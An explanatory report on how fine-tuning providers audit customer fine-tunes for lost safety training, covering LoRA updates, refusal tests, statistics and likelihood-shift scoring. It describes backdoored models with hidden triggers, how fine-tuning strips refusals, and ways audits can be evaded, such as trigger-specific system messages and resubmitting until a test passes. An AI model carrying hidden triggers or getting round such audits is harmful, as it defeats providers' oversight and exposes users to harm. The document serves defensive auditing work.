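# Checking customer fine-tunes for safety by testing the updated model

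## What a provider can examine after a customer fine-tunes a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job better or answers in a particular style. Several companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends requests to the altered model. Other companies let a customer upload a small file of extra weights, which the company applies to a model it already hosts. Both kinds of company are providers, meaning that they serve a model whose behaviour a customer has changed and must decide whether it is safe to serve.

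A provider usually has some reason to trust the base model, the one the customer started from, because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests and tested it before release. Nobody has tested the customer's version, the fine-tune. An audit takes both models, sometimes with the training data, and returns a risk score or a verdict.

Much of the research on this problem involves OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is being phased out. OpenAI closed it to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from any customer from 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tunes will run until the company retires their base models. Other companies still offer fine-tuning, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one such service, with models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

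### Weight updates and LoRA adapters

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights, and fine-tuning changes them. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ is its weight update. Together, the updates to all the matrices contain every change the customer's training made to the model.

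Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and so is storing a full copy for each customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that many services now use. They freeze W₀ and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often in single figures. For an input x, the base model's output W₀x becomes W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where the constant α/r sets how strongly the second term acts. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the base model. The LoRA adapter consists of the A and B pairs for all the matrices the customer has adapted.

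A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million weights. With r = 4, B and A hold 4,000 numbers each, so the adapter needs only 8,000. The reduction is larger in wider models. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, each matrix that Hu and colleagues adapted is 12,288 by 12,288. It has about 151 million weights, and its rank-4 adapter has 98,304. They adapted only two such matrices in each layer, which cut the file stored for each customer from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

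For any input x, BAx is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so a rank-4 adapter can change the output of a given matrix in only four independent directions. An auditor therefore has few directions to study for each matrix, although the update's effect on the model can still be large.

### How safety training gets lost

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives the customer's example answers to the customer's example questions. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve the refusals that the base model learned earlier, so the model can lose them if that helps it fit the examples, or simply as a side effect.

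In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading closed model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20. They tested the model before and after on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The harm rate, here the share of answers with the worst grade, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after fine-tuning on ten examples, and to 80.3% after fine-tuning on fifty. None of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals in general. The models still did ordinary work well, so a provider checking only for a drop in quality would have missed the change.

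Microsoft's current guidance for customers, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, gives ten examples as the minimum for a training job and adds that so few will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That is probably right for teaching a new skill, but removing refusals evidently takes fewer examples.

Researchers have not settled why refusals are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier work. Safety training may mainly shape the first few words of an answer, or its effects may sit in a sparse subset of the weights. The much larger body of pre-training data may pull the model back toward its earlier behaviour. The outcome may also depend on how closely the customer's data resemble the data used for safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a more mathematical account, in which safety depends on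 a small number of sensitive directions in the space of weights. Training on an unrelated task at first moves the model at right angles to those directions, which looks harmless, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the path into them. These accounts are compatible. If the last one is right, the size of a weight update is a poor guide to its danger, because a small change in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a large change in another direction.

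A general loss of refusals is the easiest bad outcome to find, because almost any harmful request will reveal it. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, because the harmful behaviour appears only when the input contains a pattern known to whoever made the fine-tune. Qi and colleagues made such a model as a demonstration. Without the trigger, its harm rate on their 330 test requests was 4.2%, not far above the 1.8% of the original model. With the trigger, it was 63.3%. A provider that ran the same requests without knowing the trigger would very likely have approved the model. Any test that depends on choosing the right inputs has the same weakness.

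Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the customer intends no harm. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the harm rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. (The starting figures differ from the 1.8% above because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.) Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so an average can hide a category in which the model has become much worse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the harm rate, so two customers with the same data can end up with models that differ in safety.

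*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds the same effect in models that take speech as input. In its tests, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That was the worst result across three models and four datasets, and the researchers had filtered the recordings first, so an ordinary customer should expect a smaller increase. Such a customer isn't trying to weaken the model's safety and would presumably want to be told if it happened.

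Screening training examples one by one is not enough to catch unsafe fine-tunes, which is why there is interest in examining the resulting model. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that every example can be harmless on its own while the full set serves a harmful purpose. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset also makes a model less safe, even though the data contains nothing for a screener to find.

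### What there is to look at

The most familiar evidence is the fine-tuned model's output. An auditor sends the model requests, reads its answers and compares them with the base model's. Providers' own checks before deployment mostly rely on this kind of evidence.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities can change well before the answer does. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to opening its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry", and the fine-tuned model gives 0.6. If the auditor always takes the most likely token, as Qi and colleagues did, both replies begin with "Sorry" and the test shows no change, even though the log-probability of that word has fallen by about 0.41. An auditor can measure such shifts on any fixed text, including text that neither model would write on its own.

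An auditor can also examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The auditor can run the same prompt through the base model and the fine-tune, then measure how far and in what direction their hidden states differ. Examining the weight update doesn't require a prompt. This helps when the model may have a hidden trigger, because nobody has to guess the input, but the auditor must then infer behaviour from a table of numbers. The auditor can also use the training data to choose test prompts. If the examples are in an odd format, the auditor can put harmful requests in that format too.

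Not everyone who might carry out an audit can get at all of this.

| | Answers | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Weight update | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that trains on customer data | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Host of uploaded adapters | yes | yes | yes | yes | normally not |
| Outside auditor | usually | seldom | seldom | seldom | seldom |

A provider that runs the training is in the best position to check the fine-tuned model. Microsoft, for example, receives the customer's conversations as a file and trains a LoRA adapter on them, so it has the data and both the base and fine-tuned models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) assumes that the auditor has the same materials and that the base model is harmless, so only changes from it count. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation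 Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that the customer of a closed model has no direct access to the weights. The customer can influence them only through the data and a few settings.

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model that they have already fine-tuned. If an audit compares each new version only with the previous one, the provider could approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one, so the audit should compare each version with the original, trusted model. On Thinking Machines Lab's service, the customer's own code runs the training loop and calls the company's machines for each step. The provider therefore has no finished dataset to inspect in advance and can inspect only what the customer's code sends during training.

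A provider that hosts uploaded adapters has less information about how they were trained. Together AI accepts adapters whether or not the customer trained them on its platform, and Fireworks AI also accepts uploads. The host already has the base model and can compute ΔW directly from the A and B it receives, but it may never see the training examples. The validation that Together AI documents covers the file format and whether the adapter fits its base model, both of which affect whether the adapter will run. The uploader also has more freedom than a customer who submits data, because no provider chose the training procedure and the uploader can set the adapter's weights to any values.

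Outside auditors have the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the common terms for its levels. Black-box access means sending requests and reading answers, gray-box access adds partial views such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers all hidden states and weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents and code. Developers decide what third parties get, which is often only black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute companies' reluctance to trade secrets and privacy. They mention an outside investigation of a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by autonomous OpenAI agents, in which three researchers had six days and could not query the main model involved.

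Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the networks had to the model being audited. In one task, the networks had to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of hidden states was crucial, and deeper access added little. More access did not always help the networks detect kinds of lies that were absent from their training. None of the tasks involved a customer's fine-tune, so the results apply only loosely here, but they are a reason not to assume that the party with the most access will produce the best audit.

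### Measuring how often an audit is wrong

Most audits produce a score, and the provider has to pick a threshold above which it flags a fine-tune. The detection rate is the share of harmful fine-tunes the audit flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags.

Suppose an audit scores seven fine-tunes from 0 to 10. The three harmful ones get 9, 7 and 4, and the four harmless ones get 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 7, the audit flags two of the three harmful fine-tunes and none of the harmless ones, so the detection rate is 67% and the false positive rate is 0%. With a threshold of 4, it flags all three harmful fine-tunes but also the harmless one that scored 6, so the detection rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 25%.

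AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless fine-tune. The harmful one scores higher in 11 of them, all except the pair where it scores 4 and the harmless one scores 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

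An AUROC well below 0.5 means that harmful fine-tunes tend to get lower scores than harmless ones. If every score in the example changed sign, the AUROC would be 1/12, or about 0.08, but the ranking would hold just as much information as before. An auditor who knew in advance that the order was reversed could correct for it. But if one kind of harmful fine-tune tends to score higher than harmless ones and another kind tends to score lower, neither the original ranking nor its reverse works for both.

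AUROC can also mislead about the range in which a provider has to operate. Egler and colleagues tried an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tune, with different sets of tools. When it could only read the training data, its AUROC was 0.849. With its fullest set of tools the AUROC was lower, 0.811. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, the agent that only read the data caught 23.1% of the harmful fine-tunes and the fully equipped one caught 56.2%. (These figures rest on 100 audits of just five harmless fine-tunes for each set of tools, so 1% is a single audit.)

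Low false positive rates matter because harmful fine-tunes are presumably rare. If 10 in 10,000 fine-tunes were harmful, an audit with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 6 of them, along with about 100 harmless ones. The provider would have to investigate every flagged model or turn away many honest customers.

Researchers can disagree about which fine-tunes are harmless. Egler and colleagues counted a fine-tune on Alpaca as harmless because no one intended harm, although Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals. In some apparent false alarms, therefore, the agent was correctly flagging a model that had become less safe. Two published false positive rates are comparable only if the researchers classified such cases the same way.

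## Refusal tests that decide whether a fine-tune is deployed

The most direct way to check a fine-tune is to send it a set of harmful requests, called a refusal probe, and count how many it answers. OpenAI and Microsoft both run this kind of test when training ends and will not deploy a model that fails. Both have published an outline of their test, but not enough detail for an outsider to judge how well it works.

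### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories in which the company tests every new fine-tune. Six cover hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. Two concern self-harm. "Illicit" covers advice on committing illegal acts, with shoplifting as the example, and "propaganda" covers praise or help for ideologies that OpenAI's policies rule out. The definitions of the other three, "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", do little more than refer to those policies.

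Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples in any one category fail. This is better than a single average, but a broad category can still hide a serious weakness. For example, no category is named for malware or fraud. If both fall under "illicit", as seems likely, a model that has stopped refusing requests for malware could still pass by doing well on the other tests in that category.

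OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, in a message on the job's page and in a log that the customer's software can read. It suggests adding training data aimed at those categories. This helps honest customers, but it also gives anyone studying a secret test a little information with each attempt. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own safety evaluations.

OpenAI has not published the test requests, their number, its grading method, the thresholds or the error rates, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often the test catches an unsafe fine-tune or wrongly flags a safe one.

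Customers can at least see when the test runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the log of a job that fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Training took 42 minutes. OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before making it available.

Users on OpenAI's developer forum have posted logs where the test, or part of it, is named "refusals_v3". The user who started *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* in February 2026 reported that training succeeded, but the test then hit an internal error on every attempt and the whole job failed. Others replied that the same thing was happening to them with unrelated, harmless datasets. Another user later described the same fault with two other base models in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on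 fine-tuning jobs again*. These users reported that the test failed to run, not that it gave wrong verdicts. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI fails a job when it can't complete the test. This is the cautious choice, but it leaves honest customers without a model whenever the test breaks down.

One other thread does describe what looks like a false alarm. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user had trained GPT-4.1 mini to write plans for analysing data. The model failed the safety test, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, but didn't say what had gone wrong. OpenAI may have changed the test between the two jobs, or the first model may have only just passed. This is some evidence that the false positive rate is above zero, but one anecdote isn't enough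 to estimate it.

A customer whose model fails may also have trouble fixing it. The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, but one participant in the February thread warned that OpenAI's separate screening of training files may reject a file that contains these requests.

### Microsoft's simulated conversations

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own safety check. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* dates from when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the replies contain the same types of harm. If the rate is above what Microsoft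 considers acceptable, it blocks deployment, tells the customer which types of harm it found, and doesn't charge for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have arranged different content filters for their own applications.

Microsoft does not explain how it simulates the conversations. Its *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tool that customers can use to test their own applications. One GPT-4o model devises adversarial attacks, and another labels the content risk from "very low" to "high". The check on fine-tunes may well work similarly, but Microsoft does not say they are the same test.

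Microsoft, like OpenAI, keeps its test conversations, threshold values and error rates secret. Its list of harms is shorter than OpenAI's. None of the four types clearly covers malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, the subjects on which Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests most often.

The service logs only the final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This limits how much information Microsoft holds about a customer's model, but Microsoft can't tell from the log whether a model passed easily or barely. If Microsoft later found a fault in the test, it couldn't use the log to work out which verdicts to reconsider.

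Customers can't skip Microsoft's safety evaluations by pausing a job partway, because the partly trained model becomes deployable only after its evaluations are complete. A fixed threshold also limits how much a customer can reduce a model's safety by fine-tuning it repeatedly in small steps, since every version has to meet the same threshold. A model can still become less safe, as long as it stays within that threshold.

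Neither company states which system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, it uses in its test, though the choice could greatly affect the result. Microsoft tells customers to deploy a chat model with the same system message they used in training, because it may not perform as expected with another. A test that leaves out the customer's system message may therefore measure behaviour that the customer's users will never see. The forum participant who warned about file screening recommended training with a very specific system message to keep the model refusing in OpenAI's test. That advice was for honest customers, but Egler and colleagues warn that an attacker can use the same effect to make harmful behaviour appear only when a trigger is present.

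### What other companies document

Google and Amazon offer related tools, but neither tool determines whether a fine-tune is deployed. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation that customers can request when tuning ends. Because it is optional, it can't work as a barrier to deployment. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that customers with approved business reasons can adjust content moderation for two Nova models, but controls that protect children and privacy always stay in place. These settings govern moderation and don't test a customer's fine-tune. It is unclear whether either company also runs a compulsory test of its own.

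Thinking Machines Lab relies on rules, at least on paper. Its *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor what customers do but do not oblige it to, and they disclaim responsibility for the models customers create. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to remove a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, but does not mention testing the resulting model. The terms also let customers download the weights of open models they have modified, and a test before deployment would not affect copies they run on their own machines.

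### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI will soon have few fine-tuned models left to test. In July 2026 the company tightened the restrictions it had announced in May and stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last new jobs end on 6 January 2027, and on 14 January OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, along with every fine-tune built on them. *Deprecations*, an earlier version of OpenAI's schedule, listed 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 nano. Together, these retirements cover every model in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, although the company may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

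Microsoft is keeping its service open for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised that existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027. Fine-tunes of the GPT-4.1 models will run for a year after training on those models ends. By May 2026, Microsoft also offered fine-tuning for four models with downloadable weights, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its description of the safety check names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it's unclear whether the check covers these four.

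### How much a few hundred requests can establish

Neither company has published the size of its test, so the example here is a public one, HEx-PHI. It consists of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose a fine-tune gives harmful answers to 4% of these, or about 13. A different set of 330 requests of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different count. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a harm rate p measured on n requests, it is

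SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 330, the standard error is 1.08 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (about 1.96 standard errors to each side) is 4% ± 2.1 points. The true rate could plausibly be 2% or 6%. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate for small proportions, runs from 2.3% to 6.6% if the count is 13. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests, so narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take nearly 1,500 requests.

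If the model gives no harmful answers at all, the formula returns an error of zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)³³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.009

A model could therefore score perfectly on HEx-PHI and still have a true harm rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, it would answer about 900 of every 100,000 harmful requests harmfully. Dividing 3 by the number of requests in the test gives nearly the same rate.

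The uncertainty is much greater within a single category, and OpenAI sets its thresholds by category. A model with a perfect score on the 30 requests in one HEx-PHI category could still have a true failure rate of 9.5% there. With ten requests, the rate could be 26%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 13 categories with 30 requests each, and that a model passes a category if it gives no more than one harmful answer. A model with a true harm rate of 5% in one category would pass that category 55% of the time. A much safer model, with a true rate of 1% in every category, would pass any one of them 96% of the time, but it would fail at least one of the 13, and so be blocked, about 38% of the time. OpenAI's real test may be far larger and better calibrated. Using more requests can make a provider less likely both to pass unsafe models and to block safe ones, whereas moving the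 threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

Resubmitting also raises a customer's chance of passing by luck. If the 5% model had an independent 55% chance of passing that category on each attempt, it would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Even an honest customer whose model has failed will naturally adjust something and resubmit.

All these calculations treat the test requests as a random sample of the requests that the model will eventually receive, but no benchmark is such a sample. A benchmark's requests have a particular style, usually in English and without elaborate disguises, and the confidence interval doesn't cover requests outside that style. For example, the interval for the hidden-trigger model that Qi and colleagues built doesn't show how the model behaves once the trigger is added.

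Grading adds another source of error. Suppose the grader, usually another language model, misclassifies 2% of proper refusals as harmful answers. A model that properly refused every request would then have a measured harm rate of about 2%, and testing more requests would not remove this error. If the grader makes these mistakes equally often for the base model and the fine-tune, comparing their harm rates will remove much of the error.

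### How much the result varies between runs

Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured how stable these tests are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and on Dolly, using the same number of examples from each and leaving out anything related to safety. They trained LoRA adapters for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each. They did every run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, which produced 100 checkpoints in total. They saved another 50 in a control experiment that trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

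They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with ten in each of 44 categories. A fine-tuned Mistral model judged whether each answer substantially fulfilled the request. The SORRY-Bench paper reports that this judge agreed well but imperfectly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Some of the variation came from sampling, the partly random way language models usually choose each word. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely word. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, they got five different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tunes than for base models. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request for racist abuse on one occasion and complied on another.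 On average, the Llama fine-tunes were more harmful at 0.7 than at zero, while temperature made no clear difference to Mistral. A provider that tests only at zero gets a repeatable result but may miss harmful answers that customers' users will receive at higher temperatures.

The random seed also affected the harm rate. In the most extreme case, Llama's harm rate after four epochs on Dolly was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap is probably sampling noise. With 440 requests and rates this high, noise alone would produce an average gap of up to 4.6 points between the best and worst of five identical models. The observed gap was about twice that, although it was also the largest of many the researchers could have chosen.

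For a provider, variation between seeds is a different problem from variation between repeated tests. The provider has to judge the one model that the customer wants to deploy, and if the seed has made that model less safe, the test should detect it. Seeds matter more when someone generalises from one training run to the next, because one model passing is weak evidence that retraining on the same data will produce another that passes. The provider therefore has to test every new version. Seed variation cannot easily explain the forum user's failed repeat job, because the user reported keeping the seed the same.

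With longer training, harm rates either rose or stayed at their already elevated level. Qi and colleagues had found a small decrease between one and five epochs, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the data. Training length matters in practice because OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs as usable models. The company says it tests the model a job produces, but does not say whether it tests the earlier checkpoints separately.

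Despite this variation, fine-tuning on the original answers in Alpaca and Dolly increased harmfulness substantially in every combination of model and dataset. When Llama trained on its own answers, the harm rates were much lower, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so the increase seems to come mainly from the new content in the original answers.

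The percentages are a poor guide to commercial services. Both models are small, and although the researchers describe them as instruction-tuned, the names they give are the ones Meta and Mistral use for versions without that training. Such models refuse few requests even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can remove few refusals. The results are more useful as evidence of how noisy the measurement is.

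The researchers got a very different result with OpenAI's own service, where GPT-4o mini was on average less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which would be good for users but would make it impossible to isolate the effect of the customer's data. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark, and they had to drop those questions from the remaining tests.

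One of the GPT-4o mini fine-tunes also showed a limit of counting refusals. After training on Dolly, it wrote a death threat against anyone who voted in an election, something the researchers never saw from the original model. A fine-tune can refuse more often than its base model and still give worse answers when it complies. Counting refusals can also overstate harm. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy. The judge counted the request as fulfilled, just as it did for a Mistral model that produced a list of obscenities. Fraser and colleagues recommend grading how harmful each answer is as well as whether the model refused.

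### Comparing the two models request by request

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe thresholds for the fine-tuned model's own failures, and neither mentions comparing its answers with the base model's. A comparison would show whether the customer's training made the model worse, but the result depends on how the provider calculates it.

For example, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 6 of the 330 requests (1.8%), and the hidden-trigger model, tested without its trigger, did so for 14 (4.2%). If a provider treats these as two separate samples, the increase is 2.4 points with a margin of error of ±2.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

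The samples are not separate, however, because both models received the same requests. Most requests got a refusal from both models, and only those where the outcome changed help show which model is safer. Let b be the number of requests that the base model handled safely and the fine-tune answered harmfully, and let c be the number that changed the other way. The net increase in harmful answers, b − c, is 8 in this example, but the totals of 6 and 14 are compatible with several values of b and c.

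McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only b and c. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. These are the two extreme possibilities for the hidden-trigger model:

| Which requests the fine-tune answers harmfully | b | c | Chance of a split this uneven |
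|---|---|---|---|
| The original 6 and 8 new ones | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 14 new ones and none of the original 6 | 14 | 6 | 11.5% |

In the first case the provider has good evidence that the fine-tune is less safe, even though the comparison of totals was inconclusive. In the second case it lacks good evidence, because so many outcomes changed in both directions that a net increase of eight is not very surprising. The provider can tell these cases apart only by keeping the result for each request. This takes very little extra work, because the provider already has the base model and can reuse one set of its answers for every customer who starts from that model.

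Answers vary randomly, so some outcomes would differ between the base model and the fine-tune by chance alone. The provider can estimate how many by testing the base model twice. It can also collect several answers to each request from each model and compare the average harm rates, which makes better use of a small set of requests.

A provider still has to decide how large an increase in harmful answers it will accept. With enough requests, McNemar's test will detect a deterioration too small to matter, and the research on Alpaca and Dolly suggests that many honest customers' models will show a real deterioration. Looking at which answers changed can help the provider decide. Eight new harmful answers spread across eight categories look like a general weakening of refusals, while eight about malware would give an investigator a specific reason to look at what the customer was training the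 model to do.

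## Measuring how the likelihood of held-out text changes

A refusal test covers only the answers that a model happens to produce. A provider that can read token probabilities can also write an answer in advance and measure how much more or less probable fine-tuning has made it. The provider holds these texts out of training and can reuse them for every customer who starts from the same base model.

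### The likelihood shift

Take a prompt x and a fixed answer y of T tokens. The provider runs the prompt and the answer together through each model and reads off, at every position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Neither model writes anything. The likelihood shift is the average change in the logarithm of those probabilities:

Δ(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_tuned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p_base(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

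Suppose the base model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the fine-tune gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of the whole answer triples from 0.04 to 0.12, so its natural log-probability rises by 1.10. The likelihood shift is that rise divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.37.

Dividing by T makes long and short answers comparable, but it also dilutes changes confined to a few words. If fine-tuning makes a 200-token answer 1,000 times more probable entirely through its first three tokens, the average shift per token is only 0.035 over the whole answer but 2.3 over those three tokens. Safety training may mainly shape the start of an answer, so a provider would benefit from scoring the opening separately.

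For an audit, the provider would store two answers to each harmful request, one that complies and one that refuses. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the complying answers should become more likely and the refusing answers less likely.

*GradShield* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Its experiments trained three open models on harmful examples and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot help") or "Sure". At the start, "I" was more likely in all three models. "Sure" overtook it within 10 to 15 training steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2. The gap between the two words' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, closely tracked the success rate of harmful requests. A single fixed word can evidently carry a lot of information about refusals. But these models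 were training on plainly harmful data, which is much easier to recognise than the mixture a provider would get from real customers.

### Separating harm from a change of style

Every fine-tune changes the probability the model assigns to many texts. If a customer trains a support assistant to give one-line replies, long answers become less probable, including harmful ones. If another customer trains a chemistry tutor, answers full of chemical terms become more probable, including instructions for making a poison.

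Even the overall size of the change is hard to interpret. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary factual questions about places. They measured how far each fine-tune's token probabilities were from the original model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. As they added training data, the divergence first fell and then rose sharply, most of all when the questions concerned facts the model barely knew. None of this data was harmful, but an audit that flagged every model with a large divergence would have flagged some of these.

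The natural remedy is to measure the shift on harmless text that resembles the harmful text, and subtract it:

adjusted shift = Δ(harmful answers) − Δ(matched harmless answers)

The harmless texts should match in topic, length, format and tone. The match for step-by-step instructions for a poison might be a school laboratory procedure in numbered steps. Refusals need their own match, such as a polite message from a shop that it can't find an order. With invented numbers, the correction would work like this:

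| Fine-tune | Shift on harmful answers | Shift on matched harmless answers | Adjusted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry tutor | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| Model trained on harmful answers | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

The unadjusted shift can't tell these two apart.

Subtraction is less reliable when the two sets of text start from very different probabilities. Suppose the base model opens its reply to a harmless request with "Sure" 90% of the time. The log-probability of that word can rise by at most 0.11. If the same word has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a harmful request, its log-probability can rise by up to 9.2. A customer who only wanted a cheerful assistant could therefore produce a large adjusted shift on that word. The shift might be a genuine warning, because a model that has begun with "Sure" is more likely to comply, but it isn't enough evidence on its own. The provider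 can reduce the problem by choosing harmless texts that the base model finds about as improbable as the harmful ones. Before setting a threshold, it also needs to test a wide range of fine-tunes it knows to be harmless and measure how much the adjusted shift varies among them.

The definition already includes one correction, subtracting the base model's log-probability, and there is some evidence on how much this helps. In *Refinement Provenance Inference*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could tell if a model had trained on the original wording of a question or on another language model's rewrite. They scored each example by the likelihood of its reference answer. Across six models, two datasets and two rewriting models, the fine-tune's likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, little better than guessing. Subtracting the base model's figure raised it to between 0.55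 and 0.62, a gain of 0.05 or 0.06 in every case. These scores are still weak, but each prediction was about a single training example. An audit of a whole fine-tune could average over hundreds of texts, so the gain from subtraction is more relevant here than the scores.

### Rare answers

Likelihoods are useful mainly because they reveal changes far too small to show up in a sample of answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a particular harmful answer from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the provider sampled 330 answers, as in the earlier example of a refusal test, there would be a 72% chance of never seeing the harmful one. The provider would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the answer's log-probability has risen by 6.9, which the provider can measure with one pass through the original model and one through the fine-tuned model.

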